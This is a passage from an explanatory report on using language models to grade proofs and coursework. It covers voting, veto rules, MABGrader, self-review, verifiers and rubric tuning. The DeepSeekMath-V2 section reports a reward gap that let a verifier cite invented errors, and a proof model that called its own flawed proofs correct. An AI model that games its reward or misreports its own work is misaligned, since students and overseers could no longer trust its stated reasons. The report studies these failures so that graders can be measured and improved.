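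Kohli expresses this as a number of effective votes. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. Here φ was 0.39, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Choosing models from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, from about 0.44 for two models from the same company to about 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

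Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label. They were worth 2.0 votes on a different task, which was to pick the better of two chatbot responses.

Using more accurate models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more often when they are wrong. On one set of test questions, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed. If models share errors in the same way when grading, three matching verdicts give a teacher less evidence than three independent ones would.

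### Failing a proof when any run finds a fault

In Huang and colleagues' tests on olympiad proofs, majority voting hardly changed the results, however many runs they added. The veto kept improving the balance between catching flawed proofs and passing correct ones as they added runs. This would make sense if many flaws are subtle enough for most runs to miss.

Repeating the same reading is an inefficient way to find such flaws, so Huang and colleagues also tried dividing the proof. One version splits it into chunks of a few lines and checks each chunk in a separate call. Their best version, progressive verification, checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops dividing when the pieces become very short. It rejects a proof at the first stage that finds a fault. With three stages, an obviously flawed proof needs one call and a sound one up to seven.

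On 1,000 proofs, progressive verification raised the catch rate of GPT-5 mini, since superseded, from about 66% to 82%, but it also raised the false-fail rate from 8% to 15%. Huang and colleagues rechecked 20 of these false fails, as they had for GPT-5, and found that ten of the proofs did contain critical errors. Six had minor faults, and only four of the objections were nonsense. A veto is a poor choice for a grader like Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose objections were mostly nonsense.

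A veto can also work across different models. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three cheap open-weight models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs with the help of a reference solution. A score of at least 6 out of 7 counted as a pass, and human graders had passed 341 of the proofs. Converted into the two rates used here, the results were:

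| Grader or rule | False-fail rate | Catch rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 5% | 72% | 80.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 82% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19% | 90% | 87.3% |
| Majority of the three | 9% | 84% | 86.3% |
| Pass only if all three pass it | 22% | 93% | 87.9% |

The last two rows have similar overall agreement but make different mistakes. The majority vote passed 107 flawed proofs and failed 30 good ones, while the veto passed 45 and failed 76. Someone collecting correct proofs might prefer the veto, but a teacher using it would have to explain to students why 76 good proofs failed. Of the 45 flawed proofs that all three models passed, 32 had human scores of 4 or 5, so most were near misses.

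The rates also depend heavily on the proofs. When Grayzel repeated the test on the 435 proofs that Ma and colleagues collected, the veto rejected 41% of the good proofs and the majority vote rejected 18%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded this set much more harshly, and under a veto the harshest grader largely determines which proofs pass.

Grayzel also compared the rules on repeated runs of a single model, using 200 proofs from the first set. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on 85.1% of the proofs in an average run, 84.7% with a majority of three and 88.8% with a veto. For Gemma-4-31B the figures were 81.0%, 82.4% and 84.9%. Both models tend to pass too many flawed proofs, so the stricter veto rule corrects some of their errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was already strict, and it did slightly better with the majority (90.1%) than with the veto (89.5%).

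### Sixteen grades for each proof

A small set of deliberately flawed proofs shows in more detail what voting can and cannot fix. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built this set of 48 solutions, called Trojan-Bench(H), from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each new solution, they chose a target score from 0 to 7 and inserted errors that should lower the score to that target under the marking scheme. The most common errors were logical gaps, followed by misapplied theorems.

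Two experts independently graded all 48 solutions before resolving their disagreements. They gave the same score to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.76.

Ospanov and colleagues then tested 20 models, most of them now superseded, counting versions with and without a reasoning mode separately. They compared a single grade with the rounded mean of 16 grades and with the most common of the 16. Even with a reference solution and marking scheme, the highest QWK under any of these rules was 0.69, for the mean of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's grades. They also tested most of the models with only the problem and the solution being graded, and the highest QWK fell to 0.53, for the mean of GPT-5 mini's grades.

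Repeated grading added little on average. Ospanov and colleagues report that, with the marking scheme, voting raised QWK by 5.5% relative to a single grade. They also rank voting above averaging the grades, but averaging does slightly better in their detailed results, where the mean QWK across 18 model versions is 0.35 for a single grade, 0.38 for voting and 0.39 for averaging. The effect of voting varied by model, raising GPT-5 from 0.51 to 0.62, lowering GPT-5 mini from 0.53 to 0.48 and leaving Gemini 3 Pro at 0.45.

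The gain was small partly because the models ran at a temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, of only 0.1. This made the runs more alike than they would be at a normal setting, so the test may understate how much repeated grading can help.

Many of the errors were also systematic. With the marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave full marks in all 16 runs to a solution that deserved 0. Without it, the model gave an average of 0.69 and listed the solution's main faults. The flawed solution used the same theorem and outline as the correct one, and the model seems to have matched these to the scheme without checking whether the steps worked. Different models shared some of these mistakes. With the marking scheme, the models' voted grades correlated with one another at 0.64 on average, but with the human grades at only 0.50.

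The scores are low partly because the set is difficult. A flawed solution can follow the reference closely for much of its length, so it looks right at first. Qwen3.5-27B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 0.36 here but 0.80 on Ma and colleagues' 435 proofs. The set also has 48 solutions to only six problems, so small differences between models or rules could easily be chance.

### Making a case for every grade

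If a model keeps giving the same wrong grade, asking the same question again won't help much. Ospanov and colleagues therefore ask it a different question. Their method, MABGrader, makes the model defend every possible grade and then judge the defences. To decide which defence to judge next, it uses a solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. The steps are:

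1. The model writes the best justification it can for each grade from 0 to 7, in eight separate calls.
2. In a new call, the same model rates how fair one justification is, from 1 to 5. A program converts the rating into a reward from 0 to 1.
3. Once every grade has one rating, the program gives each grade a total: its average reward plus 0.25 × √(2 ln t / N). Here t is the number of the round, and N is the number of ratings that grade already has.
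4. The model rates the justification with the highest total again, and the program updates the totals. This continues until there are 16 ratings.
5. The grade whose justification has the best ratings wins, and a tie goes to the lower grade.

The square-root term is a bonus for grades with few ratings, in case the first rating was a fluke. In round nine, every grade has one rating and a bonus of 0.52, so a grade with a reward of 1 totals 1.52 and a grade with a reward of 0.5 totals 1.02. If the leading grade gets another top rating, its bonus falls to 0.38, but its total of 1.38 is still ahead. Most of the later ratings therefore go to the grades with the highest rewards.

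Ospanov and colleagues compared the method with majority votes over 16 gradings, using three grading prompts. The table shows the best of the three votes for each model. A positive average error means the grades were too generous.

| Model | QWK, best vote | QWK, MABGrader | Average error, best vote | Average error, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
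| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.15 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |

The paper's headline gain of 26% in QWK over the grading prompt of Ma and colleagues is the average for four models, which gained 0%, 30%, 37% and 39%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest model, gained nothing over its best vote, and the plain mean of its 16 grades had scored higher, at 0.69. The three models that improved had all been grading far too generously.

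Gemini 3 Pro's results show why voting failed and the new question helped. Its 16 ordinary runs all gave the same grade on 38 of the 48 solutions, so voting could change little. One solution began by defining the wrong graph and deserved 0. The ordinary runs deducted points for the definition but gave full credit for later steps that depended on it, and their average grade was 5.25. When the model had to defend a grade of 0, it wrote that applying a theorem to the wrong graph proves nothing, and MABGrader chose 0.

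Another solution deserved 5, but all 16 ordinary runs gave it 7 because they treated an algebraic error as a typo. MABGrader produced convincing cases for both 5 and 7. Both received the top rating, and the method chose 5 only because ties go to the lower grade. The same rule would lower a student's grade for a real typo. The results for Qwen3.5-27B suggest that such severity can go too far, since its grades went from almost two points too high to one point too low.

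The bandit calculation seems to matter less than the justifications. In a separate test with Qwen3.5-27B, rating every justification five times and choosing the best gave a QWK of 0.56, against 0.57 for MABGrader. MABGrader's advantage is mainly that it needed 16 ratings instead of 40. Rating each justification only once gave a QWK of 0.40, so a single rating is too noisy to rely on.

MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, and it makes 24 calls per solution, compared with 16 for the vote. Ospanov and colleagues also chose the factor of 0.25 after trying five values on the same 48 solutions, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

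## Checking a verdict after it is given

MABGrader makes a model argue for grades it would not have chosen by itself. A simpler method is to let the grader finish and then check its verdict. In self-review, the same model reads its own verdict and keeps or changes it. (Self-review can also target the rubric, but here it means reviewing the verdict.) Alternatively, a verifier can check each of the grader's reported errors against the work.

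In self-review of the first student's algebra, the grader would receive the student's four lines, its own grade of 3 out of 4 and its criticism of the sign, and judge whether the grade should stand. A verifier would receive the four lines and one claim, that the student expanded −2(x − 3) as −2x − 6, and check whether the claim is true. The verifier can be another model, the same model in a separate call or, for a claim this simple, a program.

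### A second look by the same model

Early results for self-review were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. On 200 school-level word problems, GPT-4 was right 95.5% of the time at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on the full set of 1,319 problems because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Reviews helped when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. GPT-4 then reached 97.5%, but this method requires the answer key, and a grader who has the key has little need for the review.

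Those models are long obsolete, and they were solving problems, not grading, so their figures are only of historical interest. The warnings about method still apply. Some of the gains that earlier work credited to self-review came from giving better instructions in the second prompt than in the first. On one writing task, moving those instructions into the first prompt gave a score of 81.8, and a review then lowered it to 75.1. If grades improve when a teacher asks the model to check that it accepted other valid methods, the teacher should try putting that instruction in the original prompt.

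The other warning is that a review uses extra model calls that could have gone into a vote. Huang, Chen and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers, and with nine responses per problem the copies got 83.0% of the word problems right. A majority vote over nine responses got 88.2% right.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, all since superseded, on tasks somewhat closer to grading. In one task, the model read 908 film reviews and rated how positive each was from 1 to 10. In another, it saw 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, each with a chosen answer that might be wrong, and picked which of four explanations gave the reasoning behind that answer, much as a teacher works out where a student went wrong. In the second pass, the model saw an earlier response and could keep or revise it. The rating error in the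 table is the average squared gap from the true rating, so lower is better.

| | Rating error, first pass | Rating error, second pass | Mathematics, first pass | Mathematics, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 | 1.86 | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 | 2.24 | 77.6% | 77.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 | 2.06 | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 | 2.02 | 80.1% | 78.7% |
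| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 | 1.94 | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| Average person | 2.43 | 2.00 | 83.0% | 88.0% |

Every model's ratings got worse, while the mathematics results hardly changed. People who did the same two passes improved on both tasks. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, which are newer but also superseded, lost 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points on the mathematics questions.

Tao and colleagues also compared the review with answering again from scratch, ten times for each model. The review made the ratings significantly worse for all five models. The only significant gain was on 250 questions about the order of events, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.8 points higher with the review, although Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly.

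Part of the harm came from the prompt, which presented the earlier response as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When a neutral prompt told the models to revise only if they could identify a specific error, they revised far less, and their ratings still got worse but by a smaller amount. If a model does review its own grading, it should therefore have to name an error in its first verdict before changing the mark.

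The models could partly tell which of their mathematics answers were wrong, since they revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but they were much worse at finding the right answer. When Tao and colleagues told the models whether each first answer was right, accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with ordinary self-review. The models still corrected only 17% to 41% of their wrong answers, and a random choice among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%. The hint helped the weaker models mainly by stopping them from changing right answers.

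On the film ratings, the models were about as likely to revise a good rating as a bad one. Judging how severe a slip is, such as whether to deduct one point or three, is more like rating a review than finding a wrong step, so having a model review its own deduction may just replace one defensible mark with another.

Tao and colleagues argue that a second pass without outside information cannot reduce uncertainty about the right answer, because the model's first response adds no information to the question. That holds for a reader who has already extracted everything from the work, but a real grader can miss a line on one run and notice it on the next. This is why the veto catches more flawed proofs as runs are added. However, each of those runs starts without an earlier verdict to defend or dispute.

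A fresh reading seems to have improved the grades in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a study of exams that students take by chatting with a language model. The original grader, GPT-5.2, updated its assessment after every turn of the conversation and based the final grade on these running notes. Claude Fable 5 then graded 40 of the conversations from the transcript and the rubric alone, and matched the original grade only 35% of the time. Repeating the exercise with GPT-5.2 showed that the difference came from the approach to grading and not from the model. (Newer models have replaced both.)

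The original grader had apparently given the top grade too freely to students who produced good answers only after detailed follow-up questions. The regrading used the same conversation and grading rules, with no outside information, but it took in the whole conversation at once. It also did not see the first grade, which makes it closer to a second opinion than to self-review. Two of the researchers also regraded ten conversations without seeing the machine grades, and the original grader was at the lenient end, but ten cases are weak evidence that the new grades were better.

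Self-review can also become a formality. In Huang (2026), *ReFlect*, two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, paused every three steps to check their own reasoning against a five-point list. The tasks included olympiad mathematics, financial questions and software repair. Of 100 reflections Huang audited, 90 flagged nothing, and the reflections changed the answer in only 1 of 120 runs. A grading prompt that ends with "now double-check your marks" may likewise produce little more than a sentence confirming them.

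### Testing one reported error at a time

A verifier has a narrower task than a grader because it only has to decide whether a particular reported error is real, not what the work deserves. Suppose a grader reports 100 errors, and 70 of them are real. Its precision, the share of reported errors that are real, is 70%. A verifier then confirms 90% of the real errors and 20% of the invented ones, and the system drops the rest.

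| | Real errors | Invented errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the grader | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Confirmed by the verifier | 63 | 6 | 91% |

The students no longer lose points for 24 of the 30 invented errors. But the system also drops 7 real errors, so the students who made them keep points they should have lost.

The gain depends on how much more readily the verifier confirms real errors than invented ones. Here it confirms 90% of the real errors and 20% of the invented ones. A verifier that agreed with almost everything, confirming 95% of the real errors and 80% of the invented ones, would leave about 67 real errors and 24 invented ones. Precision would rise only to 73%, which hardly justifies the extra calls.

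This check cannot recover missed errors. Suppose the scripts contain 100 real errors and the grader found 70. The verifier never considers the other 30, because they are not on the grader's list. A perfect verifier would keep all 70, and this one keeps 63. Dropping a reported error can only give points back, so the check helps students whom the grader marked too harshly but makes a lenient grader more lenient.

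There are two ways to catch errors that the grader missed. The verifier can test the points that the grader awarded as well as the errors it reported, for example by checking the passage quoted in support of each point. Or the system can collect reported errors from several independent readings before checking any of them, so that an error missed in one reading may be reported in another.

### Why rewarding the right score permits invented errors

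In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models at DeepSeek to do this kind of checking, which they call meta-verification. They started with a verifier for whole proofs, a model grader that reads a problem and a proof, describes any errors and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0.

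They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes those with a high reward more likely. Mathematical experts had scored a sample of model-written proofs for olympiad-style problems. The reward for an analysis was:

```
reward = R_format × R_score
R_score = 1 − |model's score − expert's score|
```

R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. The text of the analysis has no other effect on the reward.

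A proof might deserve 0 because its fifth step assumes the result it is meant to prove. A model could give it 0 for that reason, or it could give 0 after wrongly claiming that the second step divides by zero. Both analyses receive the full reward of 1, so training does not push the model toward the correct one. Inventing an error in a sound proof would usually lower the score the model gives and therefore the reward it receives, but with a flawed proof the model only has to detect that something is wrong and can then cite any error, real or invented.

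To close this gap, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and used the ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier. It receives the problem, the proof and the analysis, and judges two things: whether the reported errors exist, and whether they justify the score under the rubric. Its own rating then became a third factor in the reward:

```
reward = R_format × R_score × R_meta
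```

Because the factors multiply, a right score can no longer make up for a false complaint. If the meta-verifier gives a rating of 0 to the analysis that reported a nonexistent division by zero, the reward falls from 1 to 0. The analysis that found the circular step can keep its full reward. The improved verifier also trained on the experts' ratings of analyses, so the same model learned both to grade work and to rate analyses.

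On proofs set aside for validation, meta-verification raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96. This improved the reasons a student would read for a score, while the scores remained as accurate as before.

The rise in quality is also less certain than it looks, because the meta-verifier that measured it also gave the ratings the verifier was trained to raise. Some of the improvement could come from analyses that get higher ratings without being more accurate. Blind expert ratings of analyses from before and after the training would be a better test.

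### Teaching a model to review itself

Shao and colleagues also found limits to self-review. When they asked their proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained the model to assess itself honestly, basing 76% of the reward on the quality of the proof and 24% on the quality of the self-assessment. The verifier judged both.

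Under this scheme, a model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains what is wrong with it earns 0.24. If it calls the same proof perfect, it earns 0. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

After training, the model improved its proofs for 31 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist by reviewing and revising them over as many as eight rounds. The proofs it rated highest were also better than its average proof. Again, the researchers scored the proofs with their own verifier. But experts examined the best proofs from a larger search on the six problems of the 2025 olympiad, and found that the model had fully solved five.

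This is the strongest case for self-review in any of these studies, and it involved a great deal of outside information. The experts' scores and ratings shaped the verifier, and the verifier then shaped the model's idea of a good self-assessment. An ordinary model that a teacher asks to reconsider a grade hasn't had this training on the teacher's rubric. (DeepSeek has since released newer models than the one in this study.)

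### Labelling a proof by confirmed errors

As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and expert labelling became slow. Shao and colleagues replaced it with a procedure that combines repeated grading and meta-verification:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of the proof.
2. For every analysis that reports an error, the meta-verifier makes several separate assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
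3. The system looks at the analyses that give the lowest score. If enough of these are valid, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported error holds up in any analysis, the proof receives full marks. In the remaining cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose six of eight analyses find no errors, and the other two score the proof 0 because of a gap in the same step. A majority vote would pass the proof, while a veto would fail it even if the gap did not exist. This procedure, set to require two valid analyses, fails the proof only if the meta-verifier confirms both of those analyses.

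Suppose a check confirms 20% of the errors invented by the careful grader in the earlier example, and 90% of the real errors it finds. The false-fail rate then drops from 10% to 2% for a single run, and from 41% to about 10% for a veto over five runs. In the case with hard-to-find flaws, the veto's catch rate drops only from 96% to 95%. These figures assume that every run and every check errs independently. The benefit shrinks if the grader invents the same error each time and the check confirms it each time.

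According to Shao and colleagues, the procedure works because confirming an error is easier than finding one. They also report that models learn to confirm errors from fewer examples. In their last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced expert labelling entirely. They write that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give a figure.

### Comparing a verifier's reasons with an expert's

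Kong and colleagues test the same idea more independently, because they use expert annotations to measure how good an analysis is. For each proof in AdvancedMathBench's verification test, experts analysed the whole argument, located the first fatal error and listed smaller errors that the writer could easily repair. Stopping at the first error of any kind would have been misleading, because model-written proofs often contain a trivial error before the fatal one.

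Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each verifier's analysis with the expert's, and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. This comparison is much easier than the task of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, because gpt-oss-120b was given the expert's analysis. The method is therefore useful for testing or training a verifier, but not for ordinary grading, since a teacher who already had an expert analysis of every script would not need a verifier.

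Across 11 models, the average share of invalid proofs caught fell by 12.3 points when models had to give the right reasons as well as the right verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best overall result, passing 78.1% of the valid proofs and catching 55.8% of the invalid ones for reasons that matched the experts'. The test predates the current leading models.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier from a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and measured the effect of each step on 94 proofs that they had kept out of its training. Their results convert to these rates, which count only whether the verdict was right:

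| Verifier | False-fail rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.9% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 34.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the right reasons too | 33.9% | 72.1% |
| More expert-labelled proofs | 43.2% | 79.8% |
| Correct proofs added to the training | 18.6% | 77.0% |
| Fail if any of eight runs finds a fault | 20.6% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 36.8% | 80.0% |

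Rewarding the reasons raised the catch rate by almost five points at about the same false-fail rate. Unlike the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, this gain shows up in verdicts that experts had labelled. But it is small, at most four or five proofs in a set of 94.

The choice of training examples had a larger effect. The experts had labelled mainly difficult, error-prone proofs, and a verifier trained on these learned to reject too many. Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs and added about 1,200 of the repaired versions to the training set, which cut the false-fail rate by more than half. Even before the veto, the small verifier failed about half as many correct proofs as GPT-5.5 did, though its catch rate was slightly lower. Its training included other proofs from the same benchmark, so it may do worse on unfamiliar material.

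In one group of verdicts on the full set of proofs, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Many of these complaints probably describe the proof accurately, so a verifier that checks only whether the reported fault exists would confirm them. To reject them, the verifier needs a rubric that specifies how much detail students may leave out.

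### Using a different model as the verifier

A verifier that is the same model as the grader may miss the same errors. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *QED*, which describes their open-source system for proving research-level results. In their early attempts, the same model wrote the proofs and then checked them in a separate call, without access to the first call's reasoning. The checks often missed subtle flaws. They attribute this to the two calls sharing the same reasoning tendencies.

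A verifier missed critical problems when it had to check everything at once, so the finished system splits the work. One stage compares the problem statement word by word with the original and checks the proof's citations and structure. Another goes through the argument step by step. The system can also use models from different companies to write and check proofs.

In one test, GPT-5.5 did both jobs in this system. It accepted 17 of the 214 proofs it had written, and experts confirmed all 17. This suggests that a model can usefully check its own work in separate calls with narrow tasks. But with only 17 accepted proofs, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as about 16%. A very strict verifier could also get the same result while rejecting many correct proofs among the other 197.

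Having a different model do the check may not help. In *ReFlect*, Huang tried nine kinds of check on the two older models' answers to 300 problems. Some had the model critique the answer, some ran code or applied fixed rules, and one used GPT-4o mini, which was given only the problem and the answer. Huang reports that the checks accepted 76% to 98% of incorrect answers. GPT-4o mini accepted 84% of Llama's incorrect answers and 90% of Qwen's.

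These figures probably make the checks look worse than they were. Huang counted any answer with less than a perfect score as wrong, including partly correct ones. One check had access to the right answers and still had a rate of 87%, so poor judgement by the models can't be the whole explanation. The paper's definition of the rate is also ambiguous. If it means the share of accepted answers that were wrong, a check that accepted everything would score around 80%, because the models solved only about a fifth of the problems. Still, the results show that these checks added little. The only clear rise in accuracy, from 18.7% to 28.0%, came when a program took over the calculations in the olympiad and financial questions.

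A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. Kong and colleagues had each of 11 models write proofs for 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams and judge other models' proofs. The models that wrote better proofs tended to catch more flawed ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they also tended to fail more valid ones (the correlation with the share of valid proofs passed was −0.49). A teacher choosing a verifier can judge it better by how often it catches flawed work and passes valid work in an already marked sample than by its own exam results.

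### Reviewing feedback before a student sees it

Most of the studies so far concern proofs, but Qian and colleagues designed DeanLLM to review the written feedback that a language model gives on coursework. A separate reviewer reads the assignment, the student's submission and the feedback, then rates the feedback on 16 points, three of which cover the kinds of hallucination described earlier. If the reviewer finds a problem, the system can request new feedback before the student sees any.

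To test the reviewer, three researchers labelled 200 pieces of feedback on computer science assignments. A model wrote the submissions to imitate real ones. The table shows how well several reviewers agreed with the human labels for hallucination. All of these reviewers were based on models that have since been superseded. Cohen's kappa, like QWK, measures agreement beyond chance, but it treats every disagreement alike.

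| Reviewer | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 80.7% | 0.12 |
| o3-pro, no examples | 83.7% | 0.31 |
| o3-pro, with examples | 86.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1, trained on 100 labelled items | 81.3% | 0.36 |
| Human coders, average | 89.7% | 0.70 |

Because most feedback contains no hallucination, the first reviewer nearly matched the human coders on accuracy. But its kappa was low, meaning it agreed with the human labels only a little more than chance would predict. Even the best reviewer scored well below the human coders.

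The comparison is rough because the human figures come from only 16 items that all three coders had labelled. Coders could also consult the verdicts of o3 and o3-pro when assigning hallucination labels, which may have inflated those two models' agreement with the coders.

Training on human labels gave the best agreement across all 16 points, but o3-pro remained better at finding hallucinations. Training on 45 examples with the coders' explanations, instead of 100 without them, lowered accuracy on hallucinations to 63.3%. Qian and colleagues suspect that there were too few explained examples and that the longer output made the task harder.

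The version of GPT-4.1 trained on plain labels then reviewed 2,000 pieces of feedback from ten models. It flagged hallucinations in 19.5% of the feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and in 0.5% of the feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap is large enough to suggest a real difference, but the reviewer's kappa of 0.36 is too low to establish the exact rates. No model rewrote its feedback after the review, so the study doesn't show whether students would receive fewer false complaints.

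## Tuning the rubric on graded examples

A verifier can confirm that a student wrote −6, but not whether to deduct one point or three for the slip if the rubric doesn't specify. Human markers deal with vague rubrics by marking some scripts together, comparing their marks and agreeing on how to read the criteria. Tuning does something similar for a model grader. A program compares the grader's marks with human marks on a calibration set, and a model rewrites the rubric to reduce the disagreements, leaving the grader unchanged.

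A rubric that works for people can work poorly for a model. In *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small and since superseded model, on ten questions from ASAP-SAS, a public collection of 17,043 short student answers. On four questions, the model agreed less with the human marks with the experts' rubric than without one, although on one of the four the difference in QWK was only 0.001. They attribute this to phrases such as "partially correct", which people interpret with common sense but models interpret less consistently.

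### One round of the loop

Most tuning methods follow these steps:

1. People grade a calibration set, and a program splits it into tuning, validation and test answers.
2. The grader marks some of the tuning answers with the current rubric and gives a rationale for each score.
3. The program collects the answers on which the grader and the people disagree.
4. A model reads these answers with both scores and the rationales, and diagnoses what went wrong.
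5. It rewrites the rubric.
6. The grader marks the validation answers with the new rubric. If agreement with people improves, the new rubric replaces the old one. Otherwise the program discards it.
7. After several such rounds, the grader marks the test answers, which had no influence on the rubric.

Suppose a teacher has marked 60 answers to 5 − 2(x − 3) = 3x − 4, and uses 30 for tuning and 30 for validation. The rubric starts like this:

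```
1 point:  removes the bracket
1 point:  collects like terms
2 points: finds the value of x
A sign slip costs one point. Later steps that follow
correctly from it keep theirs.
Any valid method earns full marks.
```

The grader disagreed with the teacher on eight of the tuning answers. In four, the student wrote −6 and then worked correctly to x = 3/5. The teacher gave 3 points, but the grader gave 1 because it withheld the last two points for any answer other than x = 3. In three others, the student substituted u = x − 3 and the grader withheld the point for the bracket. In the eighth, the grader reported a sign error in correct work.

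The diagnosis is that "removes the bracket" sounds like a compulsory step and "finds the value of x" sounds like a demand for the right value. The general sentences at the end were too weak to correct these impressions. The model therefore moves them into the criteria and adds examples:

```
1 point:  deals with the bracket correctly by any valid method.
          Example: with u = x − 3, the line 5 − 2u = 3u + 5
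          earns this point.
1 point:  collects like terms correctly, starting from the
          student's own previous line.
2 points: finds the value of x that follows from the student's
          own previous line. It need not be 3.
          Example: 5 − 2x − 6 = 3x − 4, then correct steps to
          x = 3/5, scores 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.
```

With the old rubric, the grader matched the teacher on 22 of the 30 validation answers. The new rubric corrects five of the other eight marks and spoils one that was right. A student had written 15 = 5x and then x = 5, and the grader now gives full marks because the value "need not be 3". The total rises to 26, so the program keeps the new rubric. (How much improvement should justify a change is a problem in itself.)

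The grader still invents the sign error under the new rubric. The old rubric didn't cause it to misread the student's +6 as −6, so clearer criteria are unlikely to prevent the mistake. Tuning mainly addresses misapplied criteria and wrong severity. The main tuning studies report only how well scores agree, so they don't show whether the grader's reasons became more accurate.

### An early version with sampled answers

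*Grade Like a Human* (Xie, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system. In each round, people score a small sample of the students' answers and explain their scores, and a model uses these examples to refine the rubric. The system omits two of the steps above, showing the model which answers the grader got wrong and testing each rewrite before the next round.

Xie and colleagues paid more attention to which answers people should mark. Their system first grades every answer with the current rubric and sorts the answers into score bands. It then samples from each band in proportion to its size, so the sample has roughly the same mix of weak, middling and strong work as the class.

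Xie and colleagues tested the system on six questions from a university course on operating systems, with answers from 40 students to each. Three teaching assistants marked every answer, and their average counted as the right score. The grader was an OpenAI model that is now obsolete. Compared with the assistants' detailed rubric, the generated rubric lowered the MAE on all six questions, by between 0.05 and 3.59 points. Much error remained, though. On a question worth 19 points, the grader was still off by 4.05 points on average, down from 4.51 with the assistants' rubric. They also describe no separate test set, so some of the test answers may have helped shape the rubric.

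The generated rubric for that question keeps the assistants' four criteria, which total 19 points, and adds five vaguer ones, such as a clear explanation, worth up to another 16. A program that added up the points could give a student 35 out of 19.

On five of six simpler computer science questions from another collection, the grader's error was higher with the generated rubrics than with only the standard answer. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model's existing knowledge was enough to judge these answers and that the extra rules interfered with its grading.

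After grading, their system also has a model read a group of answers with their scores and look for scores that don't fit the rubric or the rest of the group. The system then mixes the groups and repeats the review, so that each answer is compared with more of the others. To test this, the researchers altered some students' scores and measured how accurately the model identified them. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 72% with fixed groups and from 62% to 77% with mixed ones. Randomly altered scores may be easier to spot than a grader's real mistakes, which usually come with a plausible reason.

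### Learning rules from the grader's mistakes

*A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization* (Chu, Shomer and colleagues, 2024) describes GradeOpt, a system that repeatedly turns the grader's errors into new grading rules. GPT-4o, an older model, fills three roles. The grader marks the answers, the reflector explains each wrong mark and suggests a remedy, and the refiner turns the suggestions into a list of "adaptation rules". GradeOpt adds these rules below the experts' rubric and leaves the rubric itself unchanged, since even a small edit could distort its logic.

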